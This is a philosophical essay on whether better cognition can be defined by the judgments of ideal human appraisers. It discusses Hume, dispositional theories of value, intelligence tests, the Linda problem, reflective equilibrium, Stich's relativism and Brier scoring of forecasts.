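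The key has roughly the same role as the medical records in the example of the doctors, but it proves less. It proves that the men could taste leather and iron, but not that these flavours make wine worse. The records prove which doctor is better at diagnosis, because the purpose of a diagnosis is to be right.

Hume expected people to ask where to find such judges and how to tell them from pretenders. He answered that whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He also thought that good work keeps its admirers, as Homer had for two thousand years. But he allowed that some disagreements have no answer, since a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Even perfect judges could therefore be unable to rank some thinkers.

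### Values as what people would value

In the twentieth century, philosophers extended this approach from beauty to value in general. In *Dispositional theories of value*, reprinted from a 1989 symposium, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something of the right category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then asks what valuing is, what the right category is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The schema for better cognition has almost the same blanks.

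"We" might not agree even in ideal conditions, which *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) describes as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Suppose half of the judges who knew everything about the two doctors cared more about preventing harm, and the other half cared more about curing as many people as possible. The schema wouldn't determine which doctor was better for patients' health. We could relativise the answer to each group, but then both groups would be right, and it would be hard to say what they were disagreeing about.

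Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts that work this way. *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit 2005) uses the example of red. We are supposed to be able to know, simply by reflecting on the concept, that something is red if and only if it would look red in normal conditions. But we have to define normal conditions without mentioning the result we want. If they are whatever conditions make red things look red, the formula is empty, just as it would be empty to call a stopped clock reliable in the conditions in which it shows the right time.

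The same restriction applies to *C*. The appreciation account can specify that the judges have seen a thousand outcomes and had plenty of time to think, but not that they are in whatever conditions would make them prefer the better doctor.

### Defining "better" by using "better"

The most obvious objection to the appreciation account is that it uses the word it is supposed to define. In its original wording, cognition is better if suitable judges would appreciate it *as better*. To explain what these judges are thinking, we would have to replace "better" with its definition. The judges would then appreciate the cognition as something that suitable judges would appreciate as something that suitable judges would appreciate, and so on forever.

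One solution is to describe the judges' reaction without using "better", as the schema does by using "prefer". Lewis similarly treated valuing as a kind of desire rather than as the belief that something is valuable. This removes the circle, but the account may then count irrelevant preferences. For example, a patient might prefer the persuasive doctor because his office is closer to the bus stop. To exclude such preferences, the schema has to count only those formed with the purpose in mind. But a patient who chooses a doctor purely to get a correct diagnosis is predicting which doctor will be right, and that prediction can be wrong.

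The British philosopher David Wiggins instead accepted the circle and argued that it can still be informative. On his kind of account, something is funny if amusement is an appropriate response to it. We can't fully explain amusement without mentioning that it is a response to what is funny. But we still learn that being funny has something to do with how people respond, and that some responses are more fitting than others. Wiggins wasn't trying to explain the concept to someone who didn't already have it.

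Koons distinguishes between reductive accounts, which define a right action as one that would produce a certain response, and non-reductive accounts, which define it as one that *merits* the response. On a non-reductive account, people can approve of an action that isn't right, because it may not merit their approval. A non-reductive appreciation account would say that the better diagnostician is the one who merits our preference. This is probably true, and it may clarify how good thinking is connected to admiration. But it can't help a patient choose between the doctors, because the patient would already need to know which one merited the preference.

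The definition can also become circular through the way we describe the judges. Hume wanted judges with "strong sense", which is reasonable for judging wine or poetry, because there good thinking helps to explain good taste. But if they are judging thinking itself, we would be defining good thinking as whatever good thinkers prefer.

Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, puts a similar requirement into the conditions. He proposes that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. This can be a useful theory of right action, because it explains moral claims in terms of reasoning. But it couldn't explain what makes reasoning good, since it takes the principles of reason for granted. Smith also accepts that if no such principles are valid, then strictly speaking, all claims that actions are right are false.

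We could instead choose judges by their records, counting only people whose past predictions about doctors had usually come true. This isn't circular, but if we can score predictions about doctors, we can also score the doctors' own diagnoses. The judges would still be useful for assessing a newly qualified doctor who has no record, but their opinion would then be evidence of how good the doctor is rather than what makes the doctor good.

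Another way to avoid the circle is to take people as they actually are as the judges, without requiring that they think well. Philosophers call this rigidifying the definition, because it ties the definition to people's actual reactions, even in imaginary situations. If a drug made everyone love bad arguments, those arguments would become good on an ordinary appreciation account but stay bad on the rigidified version, because the relevant judges are people as they are now, without the drug.

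This removes the circle, since we can point to actual people without first deciding how well they think, but actual people make mistakes. If the persuasive doctor charmed most of them into preferring his diagnoses even after they saw the records, we would have to agree that he is better at diagnosis. The choice of judges is also rather arbitrary. If everyone had taken the drug before anyone thought of the definition, they would have been as justified as we are in tying "better" to their own reactions.

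This circularity defeats an account that defines better cognition entirely by people's reactions and also requires those people to be good thinkers. Wiggins's approach avoids the problem because it doesn't try to define the concept in other terms. So does the version with actual people, since it counts bad thinkers' reactions too.

### Trusting human judgment because of human judgment

A different worry is that people can only use their own faculties to check whether those faculties are any good. For example, to find out whether human judges can recognise a good diagnostician, we might compare their past choices with the medical records. But we would have to read the records, remember them and do some arithmetic, so we would already be trusting human perception, memory and reasoning.

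The American philosopher William Alston called this epistemic circularity. An argument is epistemically circular if it concludes that a source of beliefs is reliable, but we need to rely on that source to accept the premises. This differs from the ordinary mistake of including the conclusion among the premises, since the medical records contain no claim that eyesight is reliable. But a person who seriously doubted their eyesight would have no reason to believe what they had read in the records.

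Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source was in fact reliable. But he saw that this didn't help much in deciding which sources to trust, because a fortune teller could use a crystal ball to check the reliability of crystal balls. He argued, on largely practical grounds, that it is reasonable to continue with the practices we have unless we find a reason to distrust them, since we can't form beliefs without relying on some basic practice such as perception or memory.

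In a well-known optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. People discovered the mistake by measuring the lines with a ruler, which also required sight. So human faculties can fail their own tests, and passing a test that we could have failed is at least weak evidence of reliability. It isn't proof, because faculties whose errors were consistent enough would also pass.

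Epistemic circularity doesn't refute the appreciation account, since every other account of better cognition faces the same difficulty. Even a surveyor measuring a mountain has to trust her eyes. The circularity defeats only the more ambitious claim that human verdicts prove to a doubter that human judgment is reliable. Someone who argued that human cognition must be the best kind because humans have examined the alternatives and prefer their own would be making that claim.

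The need to rely on human faculties isn't an argument for the appreciation account either. We need those faculties to find out which doctor is better, but it doesn't follow that our approval makes her better, just as Neptune's existence doesn't depend on the telescopes astronomers need to find it.

### Tests and the opinions behind them

People often hope that a test will free them from relying on opinions about who thinks well. If they use those same opinions to check whether the test measures good thinking, their reasoning seems circular.

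The American journalist Walter Lippmann raised this kind of doubt about intelligence tests soon after the army used them. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) warned that because the results were numbers, people could mistake the tests for measures like a ruler or scales. He argued that people had learned to isolate length and weight, in both soldiers and bricks, but not intelligence. A week later, in *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) imagined a committee of four sports experts devising a one-hour test to measure a man's athletic ability for his whole career. The obvious check would be to give the test to people already known as good athletes, but a committee that admired sprinters would then approve a different test from one that admired golfers.

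The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." This famous answer seems to avoid the problem, and Pavese reports that it is still a popular slogan among psychologists who study mental testing. If we take it as a final definition, the tests as a group can't be wrong about intelligence, because intelligence is defined as whatever they test.

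Boring called his definition narrow and expected later research to extend it. He had noticed that people got similar scores when they repeated a test, and that different tests ranked people in roughly the same order. He wanted a name for whatever the tests had in common, and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence".

The narrow definition still depends on opinions at two points. One is the choice of the first tests. Boring could admit new tests if they correlated with the old ones, and he refused to count an animal's performance in a maze as a test of intelligence until someone had found such a correlation. But the first tests couldn't be chosen this way, because there were no earlier tests to compare them with.

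Boring also relied on opinions that had nothing to do with the tests. He mentioned army surgeons who had scored badly but whose competence he didn't doubt. He explained their scores by comparing intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. On this account, the surgeons had less power, so they had presumably taken longer to become good at their jobs. This is possible, but he offered no evidence of how long they had taken. Even for Boring, then, the test hadn't replaced other ways of judging people.

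A measurement can become better than the opinions it started from. People could tell hot from cold by touch before they had thermometers, and nobody would have trusted a thermometer that read higher in ice than in boiling water. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading. Because it matches touch in the easy cases and is more consistent in the difficult ones, there is good reason to trust it over touch when they differ.

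Something similar can happen with tests of job applicants, which psychologists check against supervisors' ratings. If two supervisors' ratings of the same employee have a correlation of *r*, and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √*r*.

The first correction to Hunter's figure, from .28 to .36, implies that √*r* is about .78 and *r* is about .6. Even a test that predicted performance perfectly would then correlate only .78 with one supervisor's ratings, because the ratings contain so much random error. So a test can be more accurate than the ratings that psychologists use to check it.

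This works only for errors that supervisors don't share. If they all overrate confident employees, their ratings will agree, and the formula will count the shared bias as part of the employees' true performance. A test that fits the ratings well will then favour confident people too. Collecting more ratings won't help, just as asking a thousand patients for their first impressions won't reveal that the persuasive doctor is often wrong.

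For the same reason, psychologists who have selected a test because it agrees with teachers' opinions of their pupils can't, without circularity, use that agreement as independent evidence that the teachers are right. They would need to check the test against something they hadn't used to select it, such as whether the pupils could later solve new problems. Similarly, high approval ratings aren't independent evidence about an AI system that engineers have trained to win human approval.

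The appreciation account survives this objection because it makes the judges the final authority and treats a test as a convenient substitute for them. But its supporters have to accept that a test could never show that the suitable judges were wrong. It could only correct a hasty judge by predicting what the suitable judges would say.

### Does preferring something make it better?

An account can avoid all these circles and still be false. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. The philosopher Crispin Wright asks a similar question about concepts tied to human responses. Even if the best judges always call something better when it is better, their judgment might be what makes it better, or they might only be detecting that it is.

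In diagnosis, the doctor's accuracy seems to explain the judges' preference. The curt doctor was right 90 percent of the time before anyone looked at the records, and the judges who looked at them preferred her for that reason. If she had been right only 60 percent of the time, well-informed judges would have preferred her colleague. Judges with different preferences would not have changed which illnesses her patients had. So the schema might be true of diagnosis, in that well-informed judges would always prefer the more accurate doctor, and still get the explanation backwards.

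Johnston used a related argument against treating many ordinary concepts as response-dependent. As Pettit explains it, we want to be able to say that a tomato looks red *because* it is red. If being red is only a disposition to look red, this is no longer an ordinary causal explanation. It is like saying a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to do so. Likewise, if being a better diagnostician just meant being someone judges would prefer, saying they preferred the curt doctor because she was better would explain almost nothing. Philosophers still disagree about how much this argument proves.

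Pettit favours a different theory that keeps the connection with human responses but avoids this problem. On this theory, "red" refers to an ordinary physical property, perhaps the way a surface reflects light. People's responses explain only how the word came to refer to that property. Speakers learn the word from how things look, and when they disagree, they try to find the cause and discount it. For instance, they might learn to ignore how a tomato looks in blue light. Favourable conditions are those in which people can best pick out the same property.

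We could tell a similar story about "good diagnostician". People might first have used the phrase for doctors who impressed them. But patients would have had different impressions of the same doctor, and medical records would have been much easier to agree on, so the phrase would gradually have come to mean an accurate doctor. In this story, human appreciation explains why people have a term for accurate doctors and none for doctors who examine their patients in alphabetical order, but a doctor could be accurate without anyone appreciating it.

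For other purposes, people's reactions may settle the matter. Suppose *P* is reassuring frightened patients. If the patients understand what the persuasive doctor tells them and feel calmer than they would with his colleague, then he is better at reassuring them, and no medical record could prove them wrong. This isn't circular either, because we can describe feeling calm without using the word "better".

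People's reactions also matter in choosing between purposes. Accuracy, health and reassurance can favour different doctors, and we can't tell from the records which matters most. Lewis's definition is more plausible here, because we may have nothing to go on except what we would value on reflection. But once people have chosen a purpose and decided how to weigh the results, those results determine which doctor is better, regardless of which one people like. If they decide that a wrong treatment counts half as much as a right one, for example, the curt doctor is ahead by 51 to 49.5.

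## Do human intuitions set the rules of good reasoning?

Medical records can show which doctor is better at diagnosis, but how to show that one rule of reasoning is better than another is less obvious, because any argument for a rule of logic or probability has to follow some rules itself. In the eighteenth century, when probability theory clashed with the intuitions of sensible people, mathematicians took this as a sign that the theory needed changing. By the 1970s, psychologists took the same kind of clash as a sign that the intuitions were wrong. Some philosophers objected that the psychologists had only intuitions to base their rules on.

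### The Linda problem

The best-known clash comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer.

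This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any *A* and *B*,

P(*A*) = P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* and not *B*).

No probability is negative, so P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*). If 20 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 20 can be feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call this inequality the conjunction rule and violations of it the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" resembles her more than "bank teller" does, even though it fits fewer women. In a longer version of the problem with eight statements about Linda, the average rankings for probability and resemblance correlated at .98.

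Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist, in which case their answer might be correct. To check this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other students to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, which gave them less reason to contrast the two. Still, 82 percent rated the conjunction higher. When the psychologists changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57 percent still made the mistake. So did 56 percent of the students asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, although a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other bet does.

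Doctors did no better with symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, and on average 91 percent of the rankings placed the combination of a rare symptom and a common one above the rare symptom alone. Almost all the doctors who answered a follow-up question said they hadn't assumed the patient had only the symptom listed.

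In one version, Tversky and Kahneman asked 58 students about the rule itself by showing them an argument for each answer. One argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, and though it is a bad argument, it convinced 65 percent. But in interviews most students accepted the conjunction rule in general, and few tried to defend their answers, with one explaining, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

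### Cohen's defence of human reason

L. Jonathan Cohen had argued before the Linda problem was published that no such experiment could show people to be irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (2008), a reprint of a 1981 paper, he points out that psychologists describe their students as prone to serious and systematic error, yet enough of those students go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. He also cites a remark that people couldn't drive cars unless they could assess uncertainty fairly well. This is a good reason to doubt that human reasoning is hopeless, but someone who is excellent at judging gaps in traffic could still get the Linda problem wrong.

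Cohen's main argument is more ambitious and relies on a comparison with grammar. Linguists work out the rules of English by asking native speakers which sentences sound right, so it would be odd for a linguist to say that all English speakers are wrong about English grammar. Speakers do make mistakes when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence. Linguists treat these as errors of performance, which they distinguish from "competence", the speaker's underlying knowledge of the language.

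Cohen thought that reasoning works the same way. He argued that to find out how people *ought* to reason, we have to start with their intuitions about particular inferences and organise these into a consistent set of rules. We work out people's reasoning competence from the same intuitions by the same method, so the two sets of rules are bound to match. Experiments can show that people make slips, fall for illusions or haven't learned some mathematics, but they can't show that the competence is faulty.

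A puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason gives this some support. The American philosopher Stephen Stich describes it in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985). People see one side of each of four envelopes and say which ones they must turn over to test a rule, such as that every envelope with a vowel on the front has an even number on the back. They need to turn over the vowel and the odd number, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong. In a similar puzzle with circles, only five of 128 students chose correctly. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people did. Cohen could say that everyone has the competence but the unfamiliar puzzle hides it. A sceptic could answer that the stamp result shows only that people know how to check stamps.

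Cohen's argument is weakest in its comparison with grammar. The practice of English speakers determines what counts as good English, so they can't all be wrong about it. But a bet on "bank teller" pays out at least as often as a bet on "feminist bank teller", whatever anyone's intuitions are. Replacing the usual theory of probability with another one wouldn't help either. Cohen had developed an alternative himself, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule holds in that theory too.

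It also isn't clear that people's intuitions form one consistent set of rules. Most of the students who discussed the Linda problem accepted the conjunction rule but also felt that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. These intuitions conflict, so at least one must be rejected, and Cohen needs it to be the feeling about Linda.

### When a bad rule passes the test

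Cohen's account of how intuitions support rules resembles one by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman thought we justify a particular inference by showing that it follows a general rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted this looked circular, but thought agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either could have. The philosopher John Rawls later called this state of agreement "reflective equilibrium".

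Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, objected that terrible rules can pass this test. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely to come up when it hasn't for a long time. They bet accordingly, and would probably endorse the general rule if asked. Their rule and their bets agree, so on Goodman's account both are justified.

Careful people believe this too. Henry Coppée, an American professor of philosophy, wrote in his *Elements of Logic* that if one face of a die hasn't appeared in very many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger." Coppée held a post at the University of Pennsylvania when the book first came out, and Goodman later held the same post.

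Stich and Nisbett's other examples include a mistake about medical treatments. Suppose a study gives these results:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

In both groups 87.5 percent of patients recovered, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment has any effect. Many people still conclude that it works, because 581 of the treated patients recovered. They often defend this conclusion by saying that most of the treated patients got better, so here too they accept both the inference and the rule behind it.

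People might reject these rules if they reflected more. Stich and Nisbett found that they could often talk people out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws of the dice could affect future ones. But they also got a few people to doubt the correct rule by arguing that a fair coin must eventually produce equal numbers of heads and tails, so extra tails must follow a run of heads. They stopped before converting anyone, for moral reasons. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and they didn't test how long people would keep a bad rule after hearing both arguments. Their objection requires only that some people would keep it, though, and Coppée still believed the gambler's fallacy when he published it in a textbook.

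A defender of Goodman could insist that the gambler's fallacy is justified *for the gambler*. Stich and Nisbett found this bizarre and thought almost everyone else would too. Their reply relies on intuitions about the word "justified", though they had just shown that intuitions about probability are unreliable. It is fair against Goodman, who was trying to explain what we mean by the word, but it wouldn't persuade someone who didn't share the intuition.

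### Asking the experts

If the gambler is a poor judge of his own reasoning, he can ask a statistician. Stich and Nisbett therefore discussed a version of reflective equilibrium in which a rule is justified if it fits the considered practice of recognised experts. This version doesn't justify the gambler's fallacy, since today's experts reject it.

They then gave a reason against their own suggestion. Suppose someone has thought hard about a rule and believes it is justified, though she knows the experts reject it. She may be foolish, but she isn't contradicting herself. If "justified" meant "accepted by the experts", she would be saying that the experts both do and don't accept the rule.

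Another difficulty is that a gambler looking for an expert in 1874 might well have gone to Coppée, a professor who had written a textbook on logic. We prefer modern statisticians because earlier throws of the dice have no way of affecting later ones, and because long records of throws don't match what Coppée predicted. These reasons for trusting the statisticians would be just as good if nobody had called them experts.

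Stich and Nisbett ended up with a looser definition. To call a rule justified is to claim that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the *speaker* thinks appropriate. Most of us mean the recognised experts, though a rebel may mean herself. If two people disagree about whose practice counts, Stich and Nisbett thought the outcome might depend on social power, personal style or historical accident, as in politics. The appreciation account left open who the judges are. On Stich and Nisbett's definition, each speaker chooses them, and there may be no rational way to settle who has chosen well.

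### Do more able people show which rules are right?

Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, looked for a less arbitrary way to choose between rules of reasoning. Psychologists had mostly reported what the average person did in each experiment. Stanovich and West instead compared who gave which answers, and treated the answers of more able and more reflective people as evidence for a rule.

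They used this against the idea that errors are only slips. If people broke the conjunction rule at random, those who broke it would be no worse than anyone else at other tasks. But ability predicts errors to some extent. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which draws partly on their research, reports correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Slips could still explain some of this, because a person with poor concentration would make more of them on every test.

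It is harder to infer from these correlations that the rules are correct. Stanovich and West proposed that people who understand a problem better are more likely to accept the right rule for it. This reasoning can count against a textbook rule as well as for it. On some problems about how much weight to give background statistics, they found that more able students were no more likely than other students to give the textbook answer, which is a reason to ask whether the textbook had the right rule for those problems.

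But Stanovich and West identified able people mainly by their scores on university entrance tests, whose writers had already decided which answers were correct. If the writers had all believed in the gambler's fallacy and written the answer key accordingly, people who shared that belief would have scored higher, and the same method would have treated their scores as evidence for the fallacy. The method isn't completely circular, since entrance tests also cover vocabulary and reading, where the answers don't depend on the conjunction rule. But using it still requires assuming that people who are good with words are also more likely to be right about the Linda problem.

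The two kinds of test may also measure much the same thing. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) note that rationality might seem to be part of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. If it is, agreement between the tests is weak evidence for the rules, because both tests could be wrong in the same way.

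When Tversky and Kahneman gave the rating version of the Linda problem to 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 percent made the mistake, compared with 82 percent of undergraduates. The graduate students may have understood the problem better, but they had also been taught the rule, and Coppée's best students presumably learned the gambler's fallacy in the same way.

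The correlations are also too small to make intelligent people a reliable authority. Correlations of .20 to .35 mean that intelligence accounts for only about 4 to 12 percent of the differences in performance. On the longer version of the Linda problem, 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science broke the conjunction rule. Hardly anyone would take that as evidence against the rule, because its proof is much more convincing than any survey of intelligent people.

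### Describing reasoning without grading it

One response is for psychologists to describe how people think without judging whether they think well. Elqayam and Evans (2011) argued for this in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, where they criticised what they called normativism, the idea that human thinking reflects a normative system against which psychologists should measure and judge it.

Their main objection was to using experiments to choose between rival standards. Psychologists sometimes disagree about whether standard logic or probability theory is the right guide to a puzzle such as Wason's. An experiment can show which theory better predicts what people do, but Elqayam and Evans argued that it can't show which one people ought to follow. They thought Stanovich and West had tried to use facts about what able people do to support a rule about what everybody should do.

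They also thought grading had distorted research. Psychologists gave untrained people unfamiliar problems and neglected questions that had no agreed right answer. Some assumed that anyone who got the right answer must have reasoned carefully, although people can also get it by guessing or taking a lazy shortcut.

This is sensible advice for much of psychology. Someone who wants to know why people think Linda is a feminist bank teller can study the effect of resemblance without calling their judgment a fallacy. *A role for normativism* (2011), a published reply, accepts that description may be right for some questions but argues that others need a normative approach. A hospital needs a normative approach to find out whether its doctors misjudge the risk of partial paralysis. The doctors in Tversky and Kahneman's discussion group would probably have agreed, since most seemed surprised and dismayed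 by their own answers.

Elqayam and Evans are more convincing about what experiments can't prove than about whether anyone can do without standards. If they are right about experiments, psychologists can describe in complete detail how the curt doctor and the persuasive doctor think without learning whose thinking is better. Judging that requires a standard from another source.

### Stich's case against our own standards

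Stich came to think that changing the judges would never solve the problem. In an article on reflective equilibrium and cognitive diversity, he argued that the most serious objection to reflective equilibrium also applied to what he called analytic epistemology, a philosophical tradition that decides between ways of reasoning by analysing ordinary concepts such as "justified" and "rational". *The Fragmentation of Reason* (Stich, 1990) develops the objection and proposes an alternative.

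Suppose another society reasons differently from ours and also has a different concept for praising good reasoning. Our reasoning is "justified" because it satisfies our concept, while theirs satisfies their own and is "justified-for-them". People in both societies learned their concept from parents and teachers. Stich asked why anyone should care whether a way of thinking satisfies the concept they happened to grow up with. He thought that only a kind of chauvinism could make this matter for its own sake. His complaint goes further than accusing people of fetishizing the intelligence of those similar to themselves, because it also covers the concepts they use to praise any intelligence at all.

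Most philosophers who give up on ordinary concepts instead define good reasoning as reasoning that tends to produce true beliefs. Even philosophers who want the study of knowledge to draw on science usually keep some role for both ordinary concepts and truth, as Solomon (1994) observes in a review of Stich's book. Stich rejected truth too, using an argument with the same structure as his argument against ordinary concepts.

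A belief is a state of someone's brain, so to call it true or false we need a way of matching brain states with conditions in the world. Our usual way depends partly on history. For example, many philosophers hold that "water" refers to H₂O because that is the liquid people were drinking and washing in when they learned the word. If another planet had a different liquid that looked and tasted the same, the belief that there is water on that planet would be false. But we could define another way of matching, on which "water" covers both liquids and the belief is what Stich called "true\*" instead of true. There are endless alternatives, and he doubted that people would value true beliefs above true\* ones for their own sake once they understood how peculiar our usual way is.

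People might still want true beliefs because they are useful, but Stich pointed out that true beliefs aren't always useful. He imagined a man who correctly believes that his flight leaves early in the morning, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had got the time wrong, he would have missed the flight and lived.

A single unlucky traveller doesn't prove much, but Stich's earlier paper has a more general example. In experiments led by the psychologist John Garcia, rats ate food with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill. They then avoided the flavour, even if the radiation came many hours after the meal. If avoiding the flavour counts as believing that the food caused the illness, the belief was false. Stich suspected that the same strategy often produces false beliefs in the wild, where many illnesses presumably have nothing to do with food.

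Such a strategy can still be a good one. Suppose only one illness in ten comes from food, giving up a harmless food lowers a rat's well-being by 1 unit, and eating a poisonous food again lowers it by 100. Over ten illnesses, a rat that always blames the food will be wrong nine times but lose only about 10 units, while a rat that never blames the food will lose 100 despite being right nine times. Stich used the rats to argue against the claim that natural selection must have made human reasoning reliable, since evolution can favour a way of thinking that usually gives the wrong answer.

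His alternative was to treat ways of reasoning as tools. On this view, one way of reasoning is better than another for a particular person in particular circumstances if it is more likely to get that person what they value for its own sake. Whether anyone admires it doesn't matter. The conjunction rule is the better tool for anyone betting on Linda, but a novelist who wants believable characters might do better by going on resemblance.

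### Relativism and its critics

It follows that no single way of reasoning is best for everyone. Two people who value different things might need different ones, and so might two people with the same values who live in different places. This is a form of relativism, but it doesn't make everyone right. A gambler who wants money can be wrong that his fallacious reasoning will help him get it, even if everyone in his society approves of that reasoning.

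The more awkward cases involve people whose bad reasoning gets them what they want. Suppose a man values his own happiness above everything, and is happiest when he believes, against all the evidence, that his colleagues admire him. If the belief does him no harm, the wishful thinking behind it is good reasoning by Stich's standard. Many people would call it pleasant but irrational. Stich could reply that they are only reporting what their inherited concept of "irrational" covers, and that he had already asked them to stop caring about that.

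Few reviewers agreed with Stich. *The Fragility of Reason* (1992), a critical notice whose author admits to clinging to truth, reason and knowledge, finds that Stich raised troubling issues but failed to undermine the tradition he attacked. *The anastylosis of reason* (1992) accepts his chapter on evolution and disagrees with the other five (anastylosis is the rebuilding of ruined monuments from their original pieces).

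The most damaging reply is that Stich's own test depends on truth. To find out whether a way of reasoning gets people what they value, we need true beliefs about its results. The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith similarly argued that truth matters to anyone who has goals, because they need it to work out how to reach them. Stich could answer that true\* beliefs would do just as well. That may be so, but true and true\* beliefs differ only in unusual cases, such as beliefs about liquids on other planets. Any sensible way of matching beliefs to the world gives the same departure time for a plane, so the argument about truth\* makes little difference to most reasoning.

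Stich's examples of useful falsehoods also look weaker once we separate what someone believes from what they do about it. The traveller didn't need a false belief about the departure time, since a true belief about the crash would have saved him too. A rat that knew there was a 10 percent chance that the food was poisonous would still avoid it, because an expected loss of 10 from eating is worse than a certain loss of 1 from going without. Unlike a rat that was convinced the food was poisonous, it could also decide to take the risk if it were starving. But a real rat may be unable to keep track of probabilities, and then the crude strategy of treating the food as poisonous could be its best option. Stich's standard is therefore more useful to thinkers with limited time and memory than to ideal ones.

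Another critic objected that there is only one world to know, so it is hard to see how there could be many good ways of knowing it. Stich suspected that the critic had a point, though he was wary of drawing conclusions about the world from theories of reasoning, or the other way round. Different methods can still suit the same world, as rats and statisticians show. If there is only one world, two contradictory answers about the same food can't both be correct, but Stich's standard doesn't require them to be.

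Labinaz (2015) points out a further problem: anyone who judges reasoning by its consequences must first decide which goals count. Stich leaves this to each person's values, but people's values conflict, and reasoning can change them. If a man stops wanting money after thinking hard about his life, whether that thinking was good may depend on whether we judge it by his old values or his new ones. In *Cognitive Success*, Schurz and Hertwig also want to judge cognition by its results instead of by intuitions, but by success they mean cognitive success. They therefore don't have to call wishful thinking good reasoning when it makes someone happy, though they would still need to persuade a person who cared only about being happy.

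Stich's standard doesn't have to mention human beings. If rats value anything, a rat's way of thinking can be good for the rat, whatever people think of it. The standard is harder to apply to a chess program, which presumably doesn't value anything. Someone has to supply a goal before we can ask how well the program thinks, and so far people have usually supplied it.

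## Can better cognition be defined without reference to humans?

A definition of better cognition without reference to humans would have to rank thinkers without relying on anyone's approval or on a goal someone chose for them. The two serious candidates are ranking thinkers by how accurately they predict and ranking them by how well they reach goals across all environments that a computer could simulate.

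### Scoring predictions

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of grading forecasts that come as probabilities. For each event, let *f* be the probability that the forecaster gave, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over *N* events,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)².

The symbol Σ means we add up the squared errors for all the events. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, while one who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

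Suppose two forecasters predict whether it will rain on each of three days, and whether the river will flood that week:

| Event | Happened? | Bold forecast | Penalty | Cautious forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Monday | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Rain on Tuesday | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Rain on Wednesday | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Flood | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.16 |

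The bold forecaster's penalties average 0.21 and the cautious forecaster's average 0.16. So the cautious forecaster has the better score, although the bold one did better on all three days of rain. Four events are too few to show which forecaster is better in general. Perhaps the chance of a flood really was 10 percent, and the bold forecaster was unlucky.

Squaring the errors makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *p* but announces *q*, the penalty she should expect is

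*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, which depends only on how uncertain she is. The second is zero when she announces what she believes, and positive otherwise. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 percent and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.21. If she says 90 percent to sound impressive, she expects 0.25. Without the squares, exaggerating would reduce her expected penalty from 0.42 for an honest 70 percent to 0.30 for claiming that rain is certain.

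None of this depends on who keeps the score. A judge who admires confidence can't favor a bold forecaster, because the judge only records whether it rained and calculates the penalty. The forecaster doesn't have to be human either. The rule does assume that forecasters want to minimize their expected penalty. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, a forecaster who is behind may have a better chance of winning with an extreme forecast.

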